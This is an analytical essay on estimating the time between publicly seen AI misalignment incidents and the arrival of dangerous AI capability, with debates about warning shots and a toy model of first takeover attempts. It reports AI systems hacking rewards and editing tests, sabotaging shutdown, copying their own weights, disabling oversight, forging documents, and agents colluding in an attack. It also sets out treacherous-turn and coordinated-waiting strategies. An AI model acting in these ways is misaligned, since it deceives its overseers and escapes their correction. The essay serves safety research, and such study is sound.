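# Can the gap between publicly visible AI misalignment incidents and dangerous AI capability be estimated?

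## What is the gap, and what would it mean to estimate it?

An AI system is misaligned when it tends to act in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Companies and outside researchers have reported many small cases, such as AI systems cheating on tests or interfering with commands to shut them down. The larger fear is that an AI will cause a catastrophe or permanently escape human control. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such an event, reports that none had been confirmed as of June 2026. The gap is the time from when the public first learns of a small case to when an AI first exists that could cause one of these larger harms. For example, if a company announced today that it had caught an AI cheating on a test, the gap would be the time from that announcement until some AI could do irreversible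 harm.

Anyone who proposes waiting for clearer evidence before restricting AI is betting that the evidence will arrive early enough to act on. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), an analysis written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that early failures are easier to control and leave more time to understand them. It adds that if very little calendar time separates the first significant failures from highly capable agents, the evidence has no time to reach researchers and decision-makers.

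### What counts as an event

A misalignment event is a case in which an AI knowingly acts against what its users or developers want. The 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, fit this description. They all involve agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps. The word "knowingly" excludes many incidents in which an AI causes harm by accident. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix, decided that the most efficient repair was to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues describe the system as working as designed. Without evidence that the agent knew its users would object, the outage counts as an accident. Other cases are borderline. The *International AI Safety Report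 2026* (2026) describes an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin them, and concludes that it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

The most familiar misalignment event is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, an agent told to fix a program might edit the tests so that the broken program passes. A more alarming event is self-exfiltration, in which an AI copies its own weights, the numbers that make it up, to a place its developer does not control, such as a rented server. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, questions whether this would be an escape, since the copy might be a separate agent with separate goals, but the developer would lose control of the weights either way.

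Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an AI away from outside systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts a case as an escape when a model uses a flaw in the sandbox to reach outside systems. It keeps a separate tally for sandboxes that its own staff had set up wrongly. Another weakness of tests is evaluation awareness, an AI's recognition that it may be in a test. A model that notices that every company in a scenario has an invented name may behave better than it would in real use.

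Some misbehaviour is deliberately hidden. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users did not intend, as when an agent conceals a code change from the person it works for. Its extreme form is the treacherous turn, in which a misaligned AI behaves well until it concludes that it has enough power to pursue its real objectives despite human resistance (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). Such an AI could pass every test until then. If every misaligned AI were like that, the first public misalignment event would also be the catastrophe, with no warning shot before it. A warning shot is a misalignment event, short of catastrophe, that gives the public evidence of a larger danger, such as a weak system's failed attempt to break out of its test environment.

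### What counts as danger

Dangerous capability is an AI's ability to cause catastrophic harm or permanently escape human control if it tried. An AI that could spread copies of itself across the internet faster than people could remove them would have it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines loss of control as humans having "no clear path to regaining control".

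The condition "if the AI tried" separates capability from propensity, which is how often an AI does something when it could. A model that can guess an administrator's password, but does so in only one run out of a thousand, has the capability and a low propensity. Loss of control takes both, as *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in leading models, points out. The gap therefore ends when AIs become capable of causing loss of control, whether or not a catastrophe follows. From then on, safety depends on how AIs behave and how well people guard them. This makes the gap hard to measure, because a small misalignment event is mainly evidence about propensity, while the end of the gap depends only on capability, and no law relates the two.

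A rogue deployment, meaning a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission, is a lower bar than catastrophe. A small one would be a few agents using a company's own computers for work nobody assigned. METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside the leading AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at that time, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

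Some of the agents that matter most run on internal models, which a company uses but has not released. The model that mainly drove the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

One common measure of AI capability is the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

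### Three dates

Let T_occ be the date when an event of some kind first happens, T_pub the date when the public learns of it, and T_dang the date when an AI with dangerous capability first exists, released or not. Then:

gap = T_dang − T_pub = (T_dang − T_occ) − (T_pub − T_occ)

The first bracket depends on how AI develops. The second, the disclosure lag, depends on how closely a company watches its models and how soon it publishes what it finds. A forecaster can therefore be right about the technology and still be badly wrong about how much warning the public will get.

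Suppose an agent inside a company first disables a monitoring program on 1 March 2031, and the first AI with dangerous capability finishes training on 1 September 2031. The time between these events, the first bracket, is six months. If the company publishes the incident on 1 April, the lag is one month and the gap is five months. If the company finds the incident late, argues about it internally and publishes on 1 December, the lag is nine months and the gap is 6 − 9 = −3 months. The technology develops identically in both cases, but in the second the public reads about the first warning three months after a dangerous AI has been trained, perhaps as an internal model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

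Nothing in the definition requires anyone to notice T_dang. A company could train a dangerous model and not know it.

### Order, width and unit

The gap is positive if the public sees an event of the given kind before a dangerous AI exists. Its width is the time between the two. A person could be confident that the gap is positive and have no idea whether its width is three months or ten years.

If a kind of event is already public, T_pub is known, and estimating the gap only requires estimating T_dang. Each month that passes without a dangerous AI adds a month to the minimum gap, but only to the extent that outsiders can be sure no company has one. If a kind of event has yet to become public, both dates are unknown, and growth in capability brings both nearer. A forecaster who moves T_dang two years earlier should therefore usually move T_pub earlier too, and the gap may change by much less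 than two years. Because of this uncertainty, a proper estimate would be a probability distribution. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance that the gap is positive and, if it is, a 50% chance that it exceeds 18 months. Reporting only the 18 months would leave out the 20% chance that no warning comes in time.

Carlsmith describes the gap in terms of calendar time, but an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, described it in terms of capability. It argued that only "a very narrow range" lies between an AI too stupid to do frightening damage and one too smart to fail at a takeover. One respondent asked whether the same was true of humans, and found it plausible if the frightening act had to be seizing a country, but not if killing many people or scaring the public was enough.

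Converting a gap in capability into months requires knowing the speed of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that danger begins three doublings of time horizon above the level at which some event first occurs. If the time horizon doubles every eight months, danger begins 24 months after the event. If it doubles every four months, danger begins 12 months after. If the event is disclosed nine months after it occurs, the remaining gap is 15 months at the slower pace and 3 months at the faster one. Doubling the speed of progress therefore cuts the public's warning by four fifths, even though the distance in capability is unchanged. The public may get little warning even if that distance is large.

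Any figure for the gap is meaningless until its author has said which threshold of dangerous capability it uses. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), who had taken part in an independent investigation of the attack, expected that advanced agents would likely be able to establish a covert, lasting rogue deployment in six months. Counted from the news of the attack, that implies a gap of well under a year. At least one reader seems to have taken the forecast to mean a full AI takeover within six months, which is a different threshold and a far bolder claim. If the threshold is instead the small rogue deployments that METR thought plausible in February and March, T_dang falls before the attack and the gap is negative, though few people would call a small rogue deployment a catastrophe.

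### A ladder of four kinds

The starting point also needs a careful definition, because each kind of event has its own T_pub and therefore its own gap. We distinguish four kinds, in increasing order of seriousness.

Reward hacking is the lowest level. Cotra describes the typical public case in early 2026 as a single agent that edited test cases or opened a forbidden answer file.

The next category is resistance to shutdown, or self-copying, in staged tests, which researchers design to find out whether a model will misbehave. *How to Count AIs* describes initial experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 out of 100 runs. The model resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself. This sensitivity to wording is one reason to be cautious about concluding that o3 has a settled wish to survive.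 The researchers had also set up the situation themselves, and no outside system was at risk.

Neither of those reassurances applies when AI agents overreach unprompted on real systems. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had meddled with real government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

At the top of the ladder, many agents act together in secret. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators.

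T_dang is the same for all four kinds. If they become public in the order of the ladder, the gap shrinks with each step up. Suppose the public first hears of reward hacking in 2028 and of concealed group action in 2031, and a dangerous AI first exists in 2032. The gap is four years counted from reward hacking and one year counted from concealed group action. Two people may therefore agree about every date, yet one promises years of warning and the other expects months because they are counting from different events. The kinds may also become public in a different order. A company might catch a group of agents before anyone has published a lesser case, or it might publish the lesser case second.

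Other scales sort the same material differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses warning levels from 0 to 5, which mostly track how far a behaviour has spread. Level 1 means signs seen only in research, level 3 means repeated incidents with a consistent pattern in products already in use, and level 5 means corrective measures no longer work. METR scores overreach and deception separately, each in four tiers, according to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. It leaves out tests designed to draw out misbehaviour, so its catalogue excludes the shutdown experiments. Both scales are suited to judging severity, but the ladder of kinds is more useful for measuring a gap, because it is easier to date a first occurrence than to agree on when incidents became widespread.

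### Public events and persuasive ones

*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a warning shot as "a non-existential public display of misalignment". An event can meet this definition without changing anyone's mind. The LessWrong question about warning shots defined them much more strictly, as events that change the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics. A respondent objected that COVID-19 would probably fail this stricter test as a warning about pandemics that threaten human survival.

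To persuade people, an event has to be timely, meaning early enough for a response to prevent something worse. It also has to be visceral, which a technically serious event may not be. A cyberattack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little impression outside the security profession. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's controls, yet people remember it because it caused petrol queues and panic buying across the south-eastern United States. The event should also be sudden and unexpected, since a public that gets used to each small step never becomes alarmed. In 2025 *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, described the response to misbehaviour documented so far as "a collective shrug", and predicted that slightly more competent escape attempts would not make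 news either.

People must be able to attribute the event to AI, which would be hard for an engineered pandemic, given that scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from. They must also respond by opposing further AI development. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, they would be more likely to demand better AI to defend against the next one. Finally, a workable policy must be ready, with advocates in a position to push it.

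Few events will meet all of these conditions, and researchers disagree about how many an event needs to meet. The gap still starts when an incident becomes public, because anyone can look up when a company published it. The date on which it persuaded enough people depends on which people and how many, and some incidents never persuade enough. A government that acts only after an incident has persuaded enough people has the length of the gap minus the time persuasion takes.

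## Should small failures be expected before dangerous ones?

Long before there were many AI misalignment incidents to study, people disagreed about whether small failures would come before dangerous ones. In these arguments, dangerous capability means the ability to take power from humanity and keep it. Some people expected a series of clumsy misbehaviours from AI systems too weak to do lasting harm. If they are right, visible incidents will come before dangerous capability, possibly long before. Others expected any dangerous AI to behave well until misbehaving would succeed, in which case the public may learn of the problem only when it is too late to do anything about it.

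### Reasons to expect early failures

Carlsmith argues that weaker AI systems are worse at foreseeing which actions people will notice and correct, so they misbehave more often where someone can stop them. Researchers also set traps in controlled environments to catch misbehavior. Carlsmith therefore expects weak systems to attempt crude deceptions that people easily spot, as adults spot children's lies. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, concluded in 2020 that if progress is gradual and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably would not keep building systems that fail in such a confusing way.

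Replies to the LessWrong question *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* described ways even a fairly capable AI could bungle an attack. An AI that poorly understood itself as a physical thing might try to seize power without making backups, not realising that unplugging one machine would stop it. An AI that cared only about the next hour might do something violent and self-destructive because a patient plan would take too long to achieve anything it valued. Both examples assume odd designs, and the person who proposed the first would not have relied on it for humanity's survival.

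In a footnote, Carlsmith gives a more general reason to doubt that small failures will come first. To want power, an AI has to understand the world well enough to see what power would do for it. Much the same understanding may let it see that people are watching and will punish a failed attempt. An agent that sees why a rented server would be useful probably also sees that the payment will appear in somebody's accounts. If an AI gains both insights at once, the period of open and clumsy power-seeking could be very short or missing, even if AI in general improves slowly.

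This doubt is much weaker for misbehaviour that serves the task at hand. An agent that edits a test to make its program pass gets its reward within the hour, so it has no reason to wait. The researcher Rohin Shah raised this point in the comments on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Shah asked why AIs would not deceive people about things smaller than taking over the world. For example, an AI might trick a chief executive into handing over all of a company's money, then spend it on something else.

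Daniel Kokotajlo, who had posed the LessWrong question, replied that the executive would try to get the money back and have the AI shut down. He argued that the theft would help the AI only if it could finish what it wanted before anyone noticed, or could use the money to put itself out of reach, perhaps by running a copy in North Korea. Shah answered that humans deceive one another all the time without waiting until they can conquer the world. Kokotajlo accepted that small deceptions should be expected if progress was slow and many different AIs were active at once, but he thought such a world less likely than not.

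Kokotajlo's reply works for an AI with long-term plans. It applies much less to an agent that exists for one task, because retaliation a week later wouldn't affect anything that agent cares about. Most of the misbehaviour that companies have made public so far seems to come from single-task agents.

Frequent retraining may also make an AI less willing to wait. Companies often retrain and replace their models, and an AI that expects its successor to have different goals loses its chance to act by waiting. The essay *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests that such an AI might make a desperate, partial attempt, such as taking over a laboratory to give itself more computing power. Current models are also very good at some things and poor at others, so an AI could easily overestimate its ability in a skill its plan requires.

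The same essay concedes that an AI confident of shaping its successor's goals might do that instead of making an early attempt. Hubinger argues that the successor will probably end up with similar goals anyway if the company builds it by modifying the current model or repeats the same training process. An AI that expects this would lose little by being replaced. Retraining therefore encourages early attempts mainly when a company changes its methods substantially between versions and the AI knows it.

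### The most overconfident AI moves first

The number of AIs is another reason to expect early failures. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) argues that if many AIs are secretly plotting, the public will learn of the danger from the first one to act, which will usually be the one that most overestimates its chances. The principle is named after a video-game player who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed.

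In titotal's simplest simulation, 1,000 AIs each guess how many years of preparation will give them an 80% chance of defeating humanity. The right answer is 10 years. The guesses are right on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two thirds fall between 8 and 12. Almost all of these AIs are reasonable forecasters, but the one with the lowest guess attacks first. Over repeated runs, that first attack most often came after about 3.8 years.

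With only 10 AIs, the usual date moved later, to about 7.5 years, but the first attack was still nearly always early, because all ten guesses are 10 years or more in only one run in 1,024. With 3 AIs, the first attack comes on time in one run in eight and at least four years early in about one in fifteen. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many separate plotters there are. titotal thinks there will be plenty, and counts each version of a company's model separately.

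In another simulation, companies released AIs over five years, starting with the weakest. Over that period, the preparation a model needed fell from 10 years to 1, and later models made smaller errors. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The AIs did win in some of the settings titotal tried. When releases stretched over 50 years and the earliest AIs needed 100 years of preparation, even the most overconfident of them was still preparing when a far better model arrived and succeeded. When the earliest AIs needed 70 years instead of 100, the first attack was premature again.

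A premature attack can still succeed. An AI that strikes after 7.5 of the 10 years it needed has less than an 80% chance of success, but the simulation doesn't show how much less. Some AIs might wait until they are nearly certain of success, but titotal argues that not all of them will, and that an AI with enough to gain might accept a one-in-a-million chance. titotal concedes that the reasoning fails if an AI jumps from harmless to world-destroying very quickly, but considers that extremely unlikely.

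The weakest assumption is that the AIs make their errors independently. A thousand copies of one model would probably misjudge their chances in much the same way, so they would count as closer to one plotter than a thousand. titotal, however, expects thousands of AIs trained in very different conditions.

### Reasons to expect a dangerous AI to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI with goals its makers would reject has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because people will then trust it and use it more widely. In Bostrom's account, years of improving behaviour persuade people that smarter AI is safer AI, so their confidence is highest just as the AI becomes strong enough to stop cooperating.

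Shah objected to Hubinger that an AI can be deceptive without being competent at it, and that people would catch the incompetent ones before any became good at hiding. Kokotajlo replied by distinguishing an AI's skill at taking over the world from its skill at deception and its skill at judging its own chances. All three could improve smoothly. If deception and self-judgement mature first, the first takeover attempt will probably succeed, because AIs will have held off while they expected to fail.

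He compared this to a mutiny. Sailors who want to overthrow their captain keep quiet until enough of the crew is with them, so the captain sees no small failed mutinies beforehand. This can happen without a sudden jump in the sailors' competence. Shah accepted that people might never see a failed takeover before a successful one. But he did not think they could infer much about the future from this, because he expected the public to see plenty of lesser deceptions first. He put the chance of an AI crime such as embezzlement at 90%, and of a failed takeover at 20%, assuming gradual progress and that the problem was still unsolved.

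### A narrow range, but of what?

Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in March 2020 in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*. He imagined an AI about as capable as a very smart human politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but people stop it when it has taken only North Korea. He thought this implausible because the AI would have to be strong enough to frighten people but weak enough to fail, and that range is very narrow. An AI within the range would probably also know that it was, and would wait. He gave about a 5% chance to a scenario in which an AI with little to gain from waiting gambles on a 1% chance of success, gets part of the way and fails.

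The respondent who challenged the narrow range expected to see AI employees embezzle money, AI assistants threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers desert, with all of them trying to cover it up. For a failed takeover to be the only frightening event, nearly every misaligned AI would have to want to take over the world. The respondent gave that a chance of perhaps 10 to 20%.

Kokotajlo then said the main point of disagreement was how many sceptics had to be persuaded. His definition required more than half. He thought embezzlement by an AI would not persuade that many, because sceptics would dismiss the culprit as an exception and point out that most AIs still behaved as intended. To convince half, he thought, an AI would almost have to try to take over the world. If convincing 10% was enough, smaller crimes would count, and he agreed that these were more likely. He also admitted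 that requiring a single event had been unfair, since a series of minor ones could be just as persuasive and was much more probable.

The claim of a narrow range therefore still stands for failed takeovers, but for little else. For humans, ruling the world is much harder than robbing a company, and there is no obvious reason the gap should be small for AI.

Even 10% may be optimistic. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on LessWrong, reports a study of how sceptics would respond to a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. Their estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.10% to 0.25%. The true shift could be much larger, because people are poor judges of how a catastrophe would affect them. titotal expects a strong reaction, noting that the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and that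 travellers were still taking off their shoes at airports two decades later.

### Can a superintelligence give a warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that "superintelligences don't give warning shots." They argue that harm does not grow in proportion to ability. An AI one tenth of the way to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any human's, will not destroy one tenth of the planet, just as primates one tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon. In their view, systems still weak enough to be harmless might show no clearly alarming behaviour, and an AI able to kill everyone would not make the sort of blunder that lets people switch it off at the last second.

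Strictly, this describes the AI at the end of the gap. Weaker AIs come before it, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that one of them might cause a disaster, but they doubt that people would draw the right lesson. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to make a biological weapon, the AI's developer could argue that the trick worked only because the AI was too stupid to see through it, and that the answer is a smarter AI. In that case the gap would be positive, but the public would have spent it working on the wrong problem.

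titotal draws the opposite practical conclusion from the same weakness. If the first serious attack comes from an AI that people can beat, they should prepare to beat it and then use the attack to win support for drastic safety measures. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with the example of COVID-19. One might have expected even the possibility of a laboratory leak to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. As of August 2025, such research continued largely unrestricted around the world.

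### Copies that wait together

Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* disputes the assumption that many AIs will plot independently. It argues that training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so its owner will run many copies instead of training a new model for each job. Most other organisations will buy access to it. Competitors will copy a training method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. The early models will then help to build the later ones. Hubinger concludes that the advanced AIs existing at that time will probably all be aligned to about the same degree.

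Deceptive AIs that are near-copies of one another have less reason to risk an early strike. An AI surrounded by rivals with other goals may strike early because it fears that a rival will strike first or that its owner will replace it. Near-copies can expect each other to want the same things, so they could all wait for the best moment and then turn on humans together, leaving no chance of recovery. Hubinger therefore expected that, by default, there would be no warning shot for deception.

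Shah did not think similar designs would produce similar alignment. Companies adapt models to very different tasks with different data, and he expected alignment to depend a good deal on that later training. Humans are also built alike and still fail to coordinate, and even perfect copies can come into conflict if their goals are selfish.

Shah also listed five ways for deception to come to light. An AI too incompetent for its alignment to be in question could do something bad that shows what its successors would do. An AI could carry out a deceptive plan badly, or try a plan that is unlikely to work because its owner is about to replace it. A human could expose it, or another AI could. Shah thought that similarity among AIs made only the last of these less likely. Hubinger thought that it also made a badly executed plan less likely, because a coordinated attack is harder to mess up, and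 that an AI whose successor shares its goals has less reason to try a plan that is unlikely to work.

One commenter pointed out that rival machines of any period tend to look alike. Nearly all fighter aircraft were cloth-covered biplanes in the First World War and metal monoplanes in the Second. But the Manhattan Project developed two different atomic bombs at once because nobody was sure which would work, and both did. Someone else imagined companies using many specialised AIs, each trained by a different method. Such AIs might not understand one another well enough to conspire, and any one of them could expose the problem.

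Part of the disagreement was again about what counts as a warning. Shah included deception that researchers discover during training, and even a well-known AI that was supposed to win a boat race but instead drove in circles collecting points. Kokotajlo had assumed that a warning would have to involve a death or the loss of millions of dollars. Hubinger required obvious real-world harm from a deployed model. Shah's standard is the closest to the one needed for measuring the gap, and by that standard the warnings had already begun.

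Hubinger's argument also depends on the copies being patient, and copies that can cooperate aren't necessarily patient. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked together, but on something far short of taking over the world.

### Fewer warnings without better alignment

Carlsmith expects fewer warnings as AI systems become more strategic, whether or not their alignment improves. A more capable AI better understands what people want to see and which misbehaviour they will catch. Training can add to the effect. If a company penalises a model for lying, the model may learn from the penalties which lies the company can detect, and avoid only those. The company then sees fewer lies and may conclude that it has solved the problem, or that the model lied earlier because it wasn't intelligent enough.

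People can also get better at detecting misbehaviour, as Carlsmith acknowledges, and other AIs may help. Whether warnings become rare depends on whether AIs get better at avoiding detection faster than people get better at detecting misbehaviour. If they do, visible incidents will cluster early and could be rarest just before dangerous capability, so a forecaster would be wrong to wait for the number of incidents to rise towards a peak.

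Climate change gives another reason to doubt Garfinkel's hope that people would stop building systems that fail in this way. Carlsmith points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, that the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and that a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions kept growing. Many companies and countries could likewise recognise that their AIs are unreliable and keep building them, because they rate the danger lower than others do or because they fear falling behind.

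### A toy model of the first attempt

A small model shows how much depends on what an AI stands to lose. It is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers, and not a forecast. Suppose an AI is considering a forbidden act. Success would gain it G and failure would cost it C, both compared with doing nothing. If its chance of success is p, the act is worth pG − (1 − p)C on average, so the AI acts when it believes that:

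p > p* = C/(G + C)

If the AI would lose four times as much from failure as it would gain from success, p* is 0.8, and the AI waits until it thinks success is likely. If the gain is instead four times the loss, p* is 0.2.

Let the true chance of success be 0 for the first generation of models, 0.1 for the next, and so on up to 1. Each generation gets one opportunity. The AI's estimate of its chance equals the true chance plus a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15. Some AIs therefore act too soon. With p* = 0.8, an AI with a true chance of 0.6 acts only if it overestimates its chance by more than 0.2, which happens 9% of the time.

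If q is a generation's true chance of success and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the AI acts with probability a = 1 − Φ((p* − q)/0.15). The chance that a given generation makes the first attempt and fails is the probability that no earlier generation acted, multiplied by a and by 1 − q. The sum over all generations is the probability that the first attempt fails, which is 20.7% for p* = 0.8 and 79.8% for p* = 0.2.

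A failed attempt is a useful warning only if it comes early enough. Suppose an AI counts as dangerous once its true chance reaches one half. The table gives the probability that the first attempt fails, and the probability that it fails before any AI is dangerous. With faster progress, the true chance rises by 0.2 per generation instead of 0.1. With five developers, each has one AI per generation, and these AIs are equally capable but have independent errors. If several act in the same generation, one of them is chosen at random as the first.

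| Setting | p* = 0.8: fails | p* = 0.8: fails before danger | p* = 0.2: fails | p* = 0.2: fails before danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 21% | 0.3% | 80% | 79% |
| One developer, faster progress | 13% | 0.2% | 72% | 70% |
| Five developers | 35% | 1.3% | 92% | 92% |
| Five developers, faster progress | 28% | 1.2% | 87% | 87% |

The 21% figure is misleading for a cautious AI because nearly all of its failures come from models that already had at least an even chance of winning, and people were lucky that they failed. A timely warning occurs in about one run in 400. For an AI with little to lose, almost every failure comes early.

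Faster progress makes a failure less likely because there are fewer generations of weak models that could misjudge their own abilities. It also leaves less time to react if a failure does occur.

Additional developers help because the most overconfident of five models acts first, as in titotal's simulations. If all five share the same error, they act together or not at all, and the result is the same as for one developer. If Hubinger's argument about copies is right, there are fewer independent developers than there appear to be.

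The results are also sensitive to bias in the AIs' estimates of their chances. The 21% rises to 31% if AIs overestimate by 0.1 on average and falls to 12% if they underestimate by the same amount. The model also optimistically assumes that the public hears of every failure.

Both values of p* could apply to the same AI. An agent that edits a test risks only a rejected answer and might gain full marks, so its threshold for cheating is low. Its threshold for attempting to take over the world could be high, because its owner would delete it if it failed. For Kokotajlo's gambler to act on a 1% chance, its gain from success must be at least 99 times its loss from failure. The model therefore predicts many small failures early on and hardly any failed takeovers early enough to serve as warnings. On this reading, Shah and Kokotajlo were both largely right, but about different events.

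### Does cheating foreshadow a grab for power?

Even if small failures come early and everyone notices them, they may be weak evidence about the risk of a takeover, because cheating on a task and seeking lasting power could have different causes. An agent that edits a test is exploiting a flaw in the scoring and has no use for power after the task ends. A company could catch many such edits and learn only that its tests were easy to edit. To seek lasting power, an AI would need goals that extend beyond any one task, and it would have to see power as a way to achieve them. Philosophers still dispute whether ordinary goals would lead an AI to seek power on a scale that threatens humanity.

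If the causes differ, fixing the small failures might even remove the evidence of misalignment. The respondent who argued with Kokotajlo thought companies would probably eliminate all the other failures gradually, until only those of patient, treacherous AIs remained. The earlier incidents would then serve as a warning only to the extent that people were willing to generalise from them.

The best reply is that minor and dangerous misbehaviour may come from the same training. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, regards an AI that aims for the wrong state of the world as much more dangerous than one that does incidental damage. But it attributes deception to ordinary mistakes in training. Trainers are sometimes confused or misinformed, so they reward a model for making them believe that things are going well and penalise it for telling them the truth, which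 unintentionally teaches it to deceive and manipulate them.

A model trained like this may learn to get a high score instead of doing what the grader wanted, and that habit applies to any graded task. On an hour-long task, this leads it to edit a test. On a year-long project, the model could score better by disabling the monitoring or gaining control over whoever does the grading, and extra computing power would help with both. Lasting power would then be a way to cheat on a larger scale, so the model could seek it without wanting it for its own sake.

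Carlsmith's version of the reply depends on fewer assumptions. It treats early lies and escapes as evidence of how well current methods align AI, whatever the motive in each case. A company that cannot stop its model from editing tests has little reason to trust the same methods to prevent subtler misbehavior. This seems right, but it only supports greater worry, and doesn't show how often test editing leads to attempts to seize power.

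To test whether small and dangerous failures share a cause, a company could train a model to stop cheating on tests, then check whether it had also become less likely to disable a monitor, which the training never covered. A common cause would look likely if both tendencies fell, but the causes would probably be different if only the cheating fell. The check would have to include cases in which the available evidence strongly suggested that nobody was watching. Otherwise, a model that had only learned which cheats people catch would look the same as one that no longer tended to cheat.

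## Which misalignment events have already appeared in public?

By early 2026 the public had seen reward hacking, self-copying and resistance to shutdown in staged tests, and overreach in ordinary use. These events are fairly easy to date but harder to interpret, because what each one shows depends on whether researchers arranged it and whether the AI knew it was acting against someone's wishes.

### Reward hacking

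The boat-race case that Shah counted as a warning dates from December 2016. OpenAI researchers had rewarded a game-playing program for its score, expecting this to make it finish the race as well. Instead it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets every time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

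That program had no representation of what its designers wanted, so it could not knowingly defy them. Its behavior was a forerunner of misalignment events but doesn't meet the definition of one. A language model can understand a request and still plan a way around it. By March 2025, OpenAI's researchers had published written reasoning in which one of their models planned to rig the tests for a programming task instead of writing working code.

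Companies now routinely check their models for reward hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, includes it among the standard safety assessments. METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating in the tests it ran for its February and March 2026 assessment, and it thinks there were probably further cheating attempts that failed.

Ordinary users also complain of reward hacking, though less than one might expect. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers posts about misbehaving agents from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, and uses an AI classifier to sort them. Of the 3,607 reports it has published, 217 involve reward hacking and 45 involve tampering with tests. Far more, 1,566, involve agents that did more than they were asked. Nobody has verified the reports. Users may also underreport reward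 hacking because a rigged test looks like success, while a deleted folder is easy to notice.

IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 study that bears on whether this sort of cheating leads to anything worse. Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding environments from Claude's development, and the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. This gives some support to the idea that minor and dangerous misbehaviour share a cause. But Anthropic had first given the model information about ways to cheat and had picked environments where those methods worked, so the study doesn't show how often the same thing happens in ordinary training.

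### Copying and shutdown in staged tests

In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published the first widely noticed cases of models trying to copy themselves. In its scenario, a model with a goal learns from a memo that its developers will replace it with a model that has a different goal. It also finds that it can access the server where the replacement will run. Some models copied what they took to be their own weights onto that server. According to OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model, published the same month, o1 did this in 2% of cases. In a related scenario, it tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases.

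The scenario used no real model weights. Later models checked the size of the files in the original version and concluded that they were too small to contain a model, so Apollo had to change the set-up.

Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* repeated the tests on newer models and varied how strongly the instructions emphasized the goal. The strongest version told the model to achieve its goal in the long term and that nothing else mattered. A milder version only stated the goal. One test, of whether a model would deliberately underperform, gave no goal. More capable models schemed more often on average, but results varied widely between tasks, and on some tasks the newer models schemed significantly less.

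In the most extreme transcript, an early version of Claude Opus 4 made hidden copies of the model file, forged a "legally binding" commitment with signatures from regulators, drafted a fake press release and wrote a script to keep restoring its preferred settings after its removal. It scheduled the script incorrectly, so the plan would probably have failed even in this toy environment. The testers were surprised to see weaker versions of the same behaviour in a few runs with the milder instructions. The version Anthropic released schemed about half as often as the early one when given weak instructions or none, but there was no significant difference under the strongest instructions.

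The tests show that a model can work out that scheming would help, but these rates don't measure the strength of a model's drive to survive. Apollo Research concedes that a model scoring 70% might be no better at scheming than one scoring 30%, and might just be more inclined to do it. Only the version with no goal gives clean evidence of a tendency acquired in training.

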